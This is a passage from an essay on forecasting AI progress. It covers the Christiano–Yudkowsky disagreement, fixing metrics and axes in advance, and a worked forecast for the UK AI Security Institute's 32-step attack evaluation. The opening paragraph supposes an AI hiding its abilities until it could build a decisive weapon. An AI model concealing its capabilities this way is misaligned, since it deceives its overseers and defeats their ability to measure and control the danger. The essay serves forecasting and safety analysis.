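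A quantity chosen in advance can still be the wrong one. Yudkowsky doubted that world output would reflect dangerous progress, partly because regulations might keep useful AI off the market. Alexander adds, on his behalf, that an AI might hide its abilities until it could build a decisive weapon. If its IQ were 200 and doubling every six months, and it calculated that it needed 800, it might hide them for the year it would take to get there. Economic growth would then look slower than expected just before the danger arrived.

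Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which past cases resemble AI. Christiano pointed to ships, computers and chess engines, which improved gradually, while Yudkowsky pointed to nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Alexander mocks such exchanges by arguing that AI progress will be slow because computers, like turtles, have hard cases. No mechanism connects having a hard case with the speed of progress. Boyd's account explains why the turtle comparison is silly, but it doesn't settle whether AI is more like ships or nuclear weapons, because Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about the relevant mechanisms.

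### Choosing the metric beforehand

A forecaster who chooses a metric beforehand also has to choose the horizontal axis, because changing that axis can remove a jump. Christiano suspected that AlphaGo would look less abrupt if someone plotted playing strength against research spending instead of time. He acknowledged that he didn't know the history in much detail, so this was closer to a prediction than to an explanation of known results. The prediction would be useful if he didn't yet know the spending figures, but a forecaster who wanted a date for the next AlphaGo would also have to predict spending.

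The choice of models also matters, as the different verdicts on Claude Mythos Preview showed. A forecaster should therefore publish the metric, the models, both axes, the type of curve and the size of error that would count as a failure before seeing the results. The forecaster should also have a reason for choosing the metric besides its fit to past data. Christiano's reason was that people are competing to improve the quantity. Evidence that a known mechanism produces both the metric and the outcome would be another reason.

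For the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack, a forecaster could fit a line to the average number of steps that leading models complete and publish the value it predicts for a later date. The forecaster would also need to say at what average complete attacks would become common. If an attempt ends at the first failed step and every step is equally likely to fail, a model that completes half of its attacks should average about 23 steps.

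Such a forecast could fail in two ways. If the average moves well away from the line, the trend in the chosen quantity has broken. If the average stays on the line but complete attacks become common at 15 steps, the trend has held but the assumed link between the metric and the danger was wrong.
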